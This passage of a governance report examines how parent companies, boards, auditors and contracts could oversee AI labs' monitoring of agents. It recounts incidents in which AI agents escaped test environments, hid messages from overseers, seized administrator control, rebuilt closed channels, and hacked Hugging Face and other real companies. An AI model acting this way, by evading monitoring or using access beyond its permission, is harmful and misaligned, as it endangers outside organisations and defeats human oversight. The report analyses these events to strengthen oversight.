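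This arrangement shortens the reporting chain. In the earlier example of four handovers, about 66 percent of awkward findings reached the parent. A finding by the lab's internal auditors goes only to the lab's board and then to the parent, which raises the figure to 81 percent. If the parent's own auditors find the problem, there is only one handover and the figure is 90 percent. Fewer handovers should help, whatever the true rate of loss is.

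Internal auditors could do much of this work without being experts on AI models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models from audits of the surrounding systems and of company governance. Model audits need scarce specialists, can hold up a release and go out of date quickly. Audits of logging, access controls and incident response rely mostly on ordinary IT audit skills and cause less disruption. Agent monitoring belongs in this second group, so a parent with an established audit department could probably start there. For the rest, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and limits what each one sees.

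Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, since well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. He acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise bad practice.

How independent an internal audit is depends on who relies on it. The lab's auditors are independent of its engineers, but less so of a chief executive who controls their budget or promotions. The parent's auditors are more useful to the parent because they don't answer to the lab's managers, but they still work for a group that may profit from an early launch. Auditors also can't credibly test a monitor they helped design. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too close to the company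 to give outsiders credible assurance. A minority investor should therefore treat the group's internal audit report as a careful self-report.

Several teams of auditors can also duplicate some checks and miss others. The lab's auditors, the parent's and an outside assessor might all test the main monitor while each assumes that another team is checking laptops. Schuett recommends coordinating the teams, partly because a board that receives too many separate reports may stop reading them closely.

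### Objections to outside checks

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a lab's internal safety processes but can't replace them. It sees three uses for assessors: confirming the lab's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise that the lab lacks. Supplying expertise is useful, but it doesn't test the lab's claims. The Forum is right that insiders know their systems best. However, it represents companies that the assessors would examine, and it describes labs as choosing when to bring assessors in and how deeply the assessors look, which gives labs a good deal of control over the evidence.

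Money seems a minor obstacle for large labs, though cost is a common objection. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, the threshold at which California treats a developer as large. As with data requests, staff time is probably the greater burden. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and fixing obvious problems through an internal review first. They accept that outside reviews may be too expensive for small companies, since some costs are the same whatever the scope.

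The security objection is more serious. Every reviewer is another person who could leak a lab's secrets or store them carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The danger is real, though the figure is weak evidence about reviewers in particular because it includes other third parties.

Other industries have ways to protect secrets during a review. Companies can record every file a reviewer opens, divide the work so that nobody sees everything, and keep the most sensitive documents on site. In mergers, "clean teams" study a company's secrets but take no part in the commercial decisions those secrets could influence. Brundage and colleagues describe a system designed to protect both the lab's model and the evaluator's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but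 only on small systems that weren't in live use.

The objection is strongest for model weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the lab's safeguards. It is much weaker for the records that show whether a lab monitors its agents. Session logs may contain passwords or research secrets, but a reviewer can read 59 of them in a supervised room and take away only a count of the faults.

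If a lab refuses even that without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. A parent company could apply the same rule to its own sample by counting a session as unmonitored if the lab won't produce its record.

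## What can a board review find, and what does it miss?

Auditors can tell a parent company that its lab's monitoring figures are wrong, but directors have to decide how to respond. Directors meet a few times a year, and most of what they know about the lab's daily work comes from papers that its managers wrote. A board review can find gaps in those papers, such as a missing test or an unexplained change in a figure. It will usually miss problems that the managers left out or didn't know about.

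### The duty to set up a reporting system

Delaware's Court of Chancery said in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to the board. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can be personally liable if they never tried to set up such a system, or set one up and then knowingly ignored it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders who sued, tests had repeatedly found listeria in the company's plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of it. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule about what managers had to report to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was central to a company that made only ice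 cream.

The Court of Chancery ruled similarly on Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it. But no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board had no regular way to receive employees' safety complaints.

The board of an AI lab would presumably also have to treat control of the lab's agents as a central risk. It would need a committee or regular agenda time, a rule on which events managers must report, and minutes showing that directors followed up. But the law requires only an honest attempt, so a poor system can satisfy it.

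Judges dismiss most of these suits early. In 2022 one rejected a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders complained that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. The judge thought this was poor oversight but saw no bad faith, and he noted that the directors had not let the company break the law. Statutes such as SB 53 may make it easier to sue the directors of AI labs, because they impose specific safety duties that a lab can violate.

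Directors usually settle the suits that survive. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, and the Blue Bell case settled for $60 million. Meta's directors settled on the second day of a privacy trial in July 2025. So directors have some reason to fear a lawsuit, but a parent company can't count on that fear to keep its lab's board well informed.

### The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee

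The clearest example of a parent's directors overseeing a lab is the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It began in May 2024 as an advisory body whose members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

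The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees safety practices in both developing and releasing models. It can require the business to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. A contract must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. On these issues, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar conditions.

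These powers are strong, but outsiders can't tell how broad they are. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of a safety decision.

The chair's right to safety information also covers only what the business's directors receive, so if managers don't tell them about a problem, Kolter doesn't hear about it either. But the memorandum requires the business to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff and technology, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation needs. The committee could therefore probably interview engineers without waiting for a board paper.

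The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee might lack the staff to verify safety practices. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the business, testified in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the Foundation was a grant-making organisation and that the business "ensures safety".

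The two boards also have mostly the same members. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the business's board. This overlap means that most of the Foundation's directors learn of news as soon as it reaches the business's board. But it also means that directors review decisions for the Foundation that they already approved at the business, and they are unlikely to be the most critical reviewers of those decisions.

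The attorneys general had required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, which appears to meet the condition. He joined the safety committee and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. He also advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. The committee now has a member who could interpret an incident log himself, but he still depends on managers to provide the documents.

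Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter has since supplied some evidence, testifying in Musk's suit that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review.

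Board review can evidently catch a launch that isn't ready. But a launch has a deadline and a file of test results, and internal research often has neither. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so a launch review would not have brought that model to the committee.

### Who knew what before the attack on Hugging Face

The dates in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August make it possible to follow each warning through the company.

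| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet and left each other messages in an internal software store | "An internal team" | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | On-call staff, who traced it to agents in a hacking test and to their messages | Advised that the test could continue |
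| 5 July | The store had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the store offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Security staff | Investigated, stopped the tests and, on 20 July, told Hugging Face of the likely link |

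The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, 46 days after the first warning. By then, two groups of employees had seen the agents' message board, one in late May and the other on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July. They closed the route the agents had used, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents rebuilt the message board by another method the day after the tests resumed.

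OpenAI found out about the attack partly by itself and partly from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity, and an OpenAI alert did start the investigation on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's network. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already cancelled some. The attack had been over for a week by the time of this exchange, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

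The date when the Foundation's committee first heard about any of this is not public. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls, and later said that the committee was overseeing the review. In its August report, OpenAI mentions regular reports to executives during the response but gives no date for the committee's first briefing. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier failures.

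What needs fixing depends on whether the committee knew about the warnings. If nobody told it in May or June, its powers were useless because the warnings stopped several levels below it. If it did know and let the tests resume, the problem was its judgement, and better reporting would not have helped. California's suit, which names the Foundation as well as the business, may eventually establish which happened.

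In fairness to the on-call staff, a network scan during a hacking test doesn't look very alarming, and they presumably deal with many false alarms. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". The summary also admits weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings.

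OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The published outline also covers which teams must respond and who can approve a restart, but not when anyone has to tell the committee.

### Earlier complaints from OpenAI's directors

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's CEO, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well those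 processes worked.

OpenAI reinstated Altman within days, after most of its employees threatened to leave. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the lawyers found that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Taylor repeated the finding about product safety in reply to Toner, and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

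Both accounts could be true, since a board can lose trust in a chief executive without knowing of any particular danger in a product. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't compare the lawyers' evidence with Toner's.

A second case involved Microsoft, which had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, a panel whose job was to approve new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the panel's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some had included results from an early version of the model, and that the panel had not reviewed those tests beforehand. In response to broader criticism from Kokotajlo and other former employees, OpenAI said it was proud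 of its safety record.

OpenAI's independent directors apparently heard about the India test by chance. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked whether the board knew about the test, which it didn't. Hagey also described a meeting at which Altman said the joint panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

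A board review can do well at checking a specific claim, as Toner did when she asked for the record behind one. Nobody had made any claim to the directors about India, so they had nothing to check.

### Anthropic's trustees and the boards of listed parents

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, which is part of what a parent company does. According to the Future of Life Institute, the trust had five trustees in late 2025, and they choose their successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic must notify the trustees of actions that could significantly alter its business.

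Anthropic's trustees choose directors, who oversee the managers, while OpenAI's committee can intervene in a particular decision. The trust has no published power to halt a model's release, but it has received some safety information directly. Under the framework in force until February 2026, Anthropic promised to send its assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities to both the board and the trust before releasing the model. As at OpenAI, this mainly helped with models that were heading for release.

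Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust innovative but very opaque. They are members of the body that reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. When they wrote in July, the trust's governing agreement was not public. They noted that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override them. They recommend secure funding, fixed terms and published decisions with reasons. The comparison with Meta has limits, because users know when Meta removes their posts and can appeal, while nobody outside a lab knows which internal test to complain about.

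Listed parent companies reveal much less about how their boards oversee AI safety. Delaware's duty doesn't cover all of them, since Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas. Microsoft assigns responsible AI to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Alphabet leaves most risk oversight to its Audit and Compliance Committee, and in 2024 its shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI to that committee's charter. Meta has one board committee for audit and risk and another for privacy.

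Nvidia's audit committee oversees information security. This would cover a break-in at Hugging Face, once Nvidia owns it, but might not cover dangerous models that people share there. SpaceX does not appear to have described a board committee for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute found that SpaceX's lab, xAI, gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 but still claimed that status in court a year later.

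An investor would learn more from how often a board committee discusses the agents working inside the lab, and which events managers must report to it, than from the committee's name. None of these companies appears to publish either piece of information. Most of them have promised a board committee by signing the White House Accord, directly or through a subsidiary, but a committee that meets twice a year and reads summaries would easily satisfy that promise.

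### What should a board paper contain?

Consider again the lab that answered the model data request. Its managers could mark monitoring green and move on. A more useful paper would read something like this:

> We monitored 94 percent of 40,000 agent sessions, against a target of 99 percent. Internal audit has checked the 94 percent figure. The monitor raised 200 alarms, of which four became incidents. It was off for six hours on 9 October. We attach a list of every case in which an agent got past a restriction, including those that staff considered harmless, with the name of the person who made that judgement. One safety researcher disagreed with our decision to restart a hacking test, and we attach her note. We do not know how many sessions one contractor ran. We ask the board to decide whether that contractor's work should stop until we find out.

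The list of cases that staff considered harmless is probably the most important part. At OpenAI, the message board seen in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would both have belonged on it. Directors learn from the researcher's note that the managers' view isn't the only one, and the request at the end makes it harder for them to accept the paper without discussion.

Even an excellent paper can arrive too late. Suppose a committee meets at fixed intervals, each paper covers events up to the day of the meeting, and a warning is equally likely to come at any point between meetings. The chance that the committee meets before the harm is then the number of days of warning divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 100 percent. For the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July, the chances would have been:

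| Warning | Days before the break-in | Meeting every 90 days | Meeting every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 46 | 51 percent | 100 percent |
| 27 June | 14 | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| 5 July | 6 | 7 percent | 20 percent |

Some events should therefore be reported to the committee's chair within a day, however important staff think they are. These might include an agent reaching the internet without permission, an agent gaining administrator control, and any restart of a test after containment failed. Even 80 such events a year would mean fewer than two reports a week, which may reassure directors who worry about getting too many messages.

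### Channels that bypass managers

Directors also need ways to hear from people whom the lab's managers don't control. A committee can hear from internal audit and meet the head of safety without the chief executive. These private meetings should be routine, because if someone has to request one specially, everybody will conclude that something is wrong.

Directors can also learn of problems through staff reports, but the reports California requires reach them only every quarter, so they have the same timing problem as a quarterly paper. Anthropic's 2024 framework also called for a way to take complaints about the officer in charge of the framework to a board member. Without such a route, a complaint might go to the person it was about.

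A 2019 settlement between Facebook, now Meta, and the US Federal Trade Commission required a privacy committee of independent directors and an outside assessor who reported to that committee every quarter. Only the committee could remove the company's privacy compliance officers. A parent company could copy this arrangement for agent monitoring, so that a lab's chief executive couldn't dismiss the person who reports problems.

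Managers may object that such channels undermine them and draw directors into daily operations. The objection has some merit, since a director who hears one engineer's complaint about a decision may not hear the good reasons for it. The committee can address this by asking managers to reply before it acts, except when an agent is still out of control.

Cautious lawyers may also object to detailed board papers and minutes, because directors who ignore a warning are easier to sue than directors who never received one. But keeping directors ignorant is risky too. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases went ahead largely because the boards had no regular way of hearing about safety.

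An employee could have used such a channel to tell the committee about the agents' internet access in late May. The channel would not have helped during the attack, which nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed at the time.

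## How are testing contractors and other partners checked?

Labs hand some of their riskiest tests to other companies, such as Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States. Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which a lab's model tries to hack its way to a hidden piece of information. Labs often switch off the model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them. In 2026, models from four labs got out of Irregular's simulations and into real organisations' systems, and none of the labs is known to have noticed at the time.

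### Four labs and one contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest account by a lab. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Within two days it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models broke into three organisations. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

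Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website, and OpenAI (2026) then disclosed the attack. Meta and Google spoke publicly only after reporters had the story. Meta confirmed its incident after The Information, a technology news site, reported it, according to Fortune (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, and Google then confirmed it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular says it told all affected labs in late July.

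| Lab | When the tests ran | Who noticed | Public disclosure | How the lab explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, searching old records | 30 July, 7 days after the search began | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | Not public | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August, 6 days after OpenAI heard | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | 5 August, the day of the press report | An error by Irregular |
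| Google | May | Irregular apparently told Google in late July | 18 September, about seven weeks after Google heard | Unintended internet access; the model thought the targets were part of the test |

Meta blamed its contractor most bluntly. Its spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic wrote that both companies could have checked the internet connections and reviewed the logs more carefully, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach seems more useful, because a lab that blames its contractor may not ask why its own staff missed the problem for three months.

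Google told the three companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the authorities. It saw no need to announce the incidents publicly because Gemini had stopped by itself each time, which Google took as a sign that its safety measures had worked. It is reassuring that Gemini stopped, but by then it had already used other people's passwords. That it stopped also doesn't show whether the contractor's environment was safe for other labs' models.

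### Did all the incidents have the same cause?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures up to that point to one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real website's address. The test environment could reach the internet, so a few models attacked the real site.

The evidence supports a shared weakness in how Irregular controlled internet access, but not a single faulty scenario. In Anthropic's account, the three incidents happened in three different scenarios, and only one involved a matching name. The accounts do agree that models could reach the internet from Irregular's environments when they weren't supposed to. *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Irregular linked Meta's case to the same environment. Irregular later told reporters that Google's case involved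 the same problem.

The weakness may have been partly due to incomplete records. Irregular sometimes gives models internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it. If a lab and its contractor don't record which tests should have access, each can believe in good faith that the other has agreed to its understanding of the setup.

Outsiders still don't know how many incidents there were. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, criticised Irregular for not giving a total. Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, although Google's case wasn't yet public. It may have counted as relevant only the customers that planned to comment.

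### The risk of sharing a contractor

Labs that share a contractor are more likely to have failures at the same time, even if sharing makes no single lab less safe. Suppose each contractor has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year. If four labs use separate contractors and faults are independent, the chance that at least one lab is affected is about 19 percent, and the chance that all four are affected is about 1 in 160,000. If they share one contractor, the chance that any lab is affected falls to 5 percent, but a single fault can affect all four.

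A shared contractor could also notice rare faults sooner. If a fault shows up in one run in 10,000, a lab that examines 10,000 of its own runs has a 63 percent chance of seeing it, while a contractor that examines 40,000 runs from four labs has a 98 percent chance. Irregular was in the best position to spot the pattern, but judging by the labs' accounts, nobody was watching closely enough.

None of the labs appears to have had a warning about Irregular before late July. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its records and alert Irregular. Irregular in turn alerted OpenAI on 29 July to a different incident. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the fault at Irregular might have lasted much longer.

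### How other industries check their suppliers

Drug companies often pay outside laboratories to test their products, and EU manufacturing rules hold the company responsible for its choice of laboratory. The company must assess the laboratory's competence before signing a contract, and the contract must let the company audit the work. The laboratory can't pass the work to a subcontractor without the company's approval. US defence contractors must similarly write the government's cybersecurity rules into their contracts with subcontractors that handle sensitive information.

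Technology suppliers often offer customers a SOC 2 report as their standard security report. It covers controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over areas such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. The supplier can leave out its subcontractors' controls and some of its own systems, so a customer should read the description of the system before the auditor's opinion.

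Deadlines for reporting incidents vary. US defence contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Under EU privacy law, a company that processes personal data for another company must report a breach to that company "without undue delay".

The same five methods could work for an AI lab's partners, though the details would differ:

| Method | Testing contractor | Cloud host | Data supplier |
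|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before the contract | Try to reach the internet from a sample test environment | Find out which of the host's staff could copy model weights | Check where the data come from and whether the supplier may sell them |
| Controls passed down to subcontractors | Same isolation and logging rules for any firm that hosts the tests | Same access rules for maintenance firms | Same confidentiality rules for freelancers who label data |
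| SOC 2 report | Useful on staff access; may leave out the test environments | Useful on physical security and access | Useful on storage, but not on whether the data are accurate |
| Deadline for incident notice | Any run that leaves its permitted scope | Any unauthorised access to the lab's machines | Any leak or tampering |
| Right to inspect | Read run logs, chosen at random | Usually through an independent auditor | Recheck a random sample of the data |

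A lab's bargaining power also varies by partner. A large lab can probably dictate terms to a small testing firm, but it has less influence over a cloud host with thousands of other customers, especially if that host owns part of the lab, as Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic.

Most of these methods could easily have missed the fault at Irregular. A SOC 2 auditor might never open a test environment, and an assessment before the contract would soon be out of date because contractors keep building new scenarios. A reviewer who sampled 5 percent of Anthropic's 141,006 run logs at random would have had about a 26 percent chance of including any of the six bad runs, and would have needed to sample about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance.

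Trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment before each test takes little effort. It would probably have revealed the connection that, according to Anthropic, somebody had left open and its models used. It would not have stopped the models that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke out through an unknown software flaw.

### Five terms for a testing contract

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for cybersecurity staff, argues that contracts for AI testing usually cover one test at a time. It proposes that they also cover the equipment and software behind the test. The first two terms below adapt practices that Anthropic now asks of its testers, the third and fourth adapt the commentary's ideas, and the fifth comes from the drug industry. The deadlines are suggestions.

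| Term the lab should want | The contractor's likely objection |
|---|---|
| 1. "Before each set of runs, we will test that the environment cannot reach the internet, unless you have approved access in writing. We will send you the result." | Labs want results within two or three days, and some tests need the internet to be realistic. |
| 2. "We will monitor every run as it happens and stop any run that leaves its agreed scope." | Hacking tests are full of suspicious activity, so false alarms will ruin valid tests. |
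| 3. "We will tell you within 24 hours of finding a serious fault in anything your runs used, even if we find it during another customer's test." | This could expose other customers' secrets, and early reports are often wrong. |
| 4. "We will keep a record of each run's software version, network rules, targets and safeguards for two years. If we find a fault, we will tell you within five days which of your runs it affected." | Storage costs money, and a lab that knows the targets could train its model to pass. |
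| 5. "You or an agreed reviewer may inspect the environment and logs at two days' notice. Any subcontractor must accept these same terms." | A lab could use inspections to put pressure on the people who are supposed to judge its model. |

Irregular's experience gives some support to the objection about false alarms. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that existing monitoring tools flag much of the hacking the tests are meant to produce. A simpler alarm might avoid this problem. In an environment that should have no internet access, any outside connection except the one to the model is a reason to stop the test.

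Monitoring can work even when a tester allows internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately let models use the internet in a hacking test that began on 25 July, and some, including one from OpenAI, went beyond the test's limits. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, which would have broken the third term.

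A contractor can give a lab a useful warning without naming its other customers, so the objection about their secrets is weaker than it sounds. The contractor could say that a certain version of an environment had an open connection between two dates, and list the lab's own runs in that period. Irregular told OpenAI that the same environment had also affected other labs, so some sharing is evidently possible.

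Inspections pose a harder problem because outside evaluators already face what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls "a lopsided power dynamic" with the labs. A reviewer chosen by both the lab and the contractor could check that the testing environment is secure without seeing how the contractor scores the model. The lab would get less detail, but a parent company or investor could more easily believe the contractor's findings.

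### What the labs changed

Anthropic has announced the most detailed changes. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to the practices listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable, since models given impossible tasks tend to look for other routes. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model leaves its scope.

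Anthropic also wants testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the environment, whereas the statement about access becomes false. Anthropic's models had received such a false statement and often explained away the evidence against it.

Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records, after the tests ended. Outside testing has now resumed under the new practices. Anthropic has not described how it will confirm that testers follow them, so a parent company or investor has only the promises of companies that Anthropic pays or supplies with models.

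OpenAI promised in August to review how it identifies risky outside tests, approves internet access and learns of incidents. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had worked with the tester on changes to its processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Meta told The News and other outlets that it was investigating. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced new rules for its contractors in general.

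Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge the firm's security assumptions. An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular also cut off internet access for all models it tests until it can contain them better (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). This is the safest short-term response, but it makes the tests less realistic, so they may understate what a model could do for a real attacker. Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, acknowledged in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the firm needs to work with the labs on better tools. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep using the firm, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

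### Do labs share contractor incidents?

Labs have a channel that could carry such warnings, but there is no public evidence that they used it here. The Frontier Model Forum's member firms, which include all four affected labs, agreed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The examples of vulnerabilities in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* are ways to defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks. An open connection at a contractor is a flaw in the test environment, so a lab could reasonably doubt whether the agreement covers it. The Forum does not appear to have commented publicly on the Irregular incidents.

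The contractor knew most about the fault but might not have been able to use the channel. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced a plan to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Testing firms would be a sensible group to include next.

On 4 August, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations brought together by Nvidia made a broader proposal. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, including those involving suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. No single company could control the exchange's findings. One security executive told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, since news outlets never report on an agent that tests a boundary and fails.

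These schemes depend on companies choosing to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that current legal duties don't reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated either. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that licensed outside verifiers should examine the labs, and point out that nobody could have forced the companies to disclose. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes licensed verification, but Google's seven weeks of silence support the point.

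In the meantime, a parent company can keep a list of every testing contractor, cloud host and data supplier its labs use. In early August, before Google confirmed anything, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* noted that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Anyone with a stake in Google could have asked that week whether its models had been affected too.

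## How do conflicts of interest distort self-reported safety information?

Anyone who asked Google in early August about its testing contractor would have received an answer from people who work for Google. Those people had a conflict of interest, a stake that gives someone a reason to report or accept something other than what the evidence shows. A conflict doesn't mean anyone acted on it, but it makes good news less convincing, because the reader can't be sure the same people would have reported bad news.

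### Who gains from good news?

The people closest to the evidence often work in a unit that is waiting to launch a model. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as OpenAI's head of safety while the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive in charge of both. Such an executive can settle disagreements between safety and research quickly, but any delay the safety staff ask for also slows the research that the same executive oversees.

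Managers who own shares gain from a high share price on the day they sell. ETV Bharat reported in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion. *Short Changing Compliance*, a paper on corporate law, argues that paying managers in shares leads them to spend too little on compliance. The benefits of that spending come over many years, while managers care mainly about the years before they sell. Investors can't easily correct this, because companies disclose little or nothing about their compliance work.

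A parent company has a similar motive when its group prepares to go public. In August, ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI was preparing a public offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion and might take place in 2027. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's large stake would rise or fall with the share price.

Some investors also rent computers to the lab or resell its models, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. Suppose such an investor rents a lab $10 billion of computers a year and keeps 30 percent as profit. If the lab paused its training for three months and cut its rental by $1 billion, the investor would lose $300 million in profit even if the value of its stake in the lab didn't change. Google's interests are more mixed, because it might also gain from a rival's delay.

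In most groups, engineers, managers, the parent company and investors all benefit from favorable safety reports. A false report of no problems can therefore pass through several people without reaching anyone who has an incentive to question it.

### Four kinds of distortion

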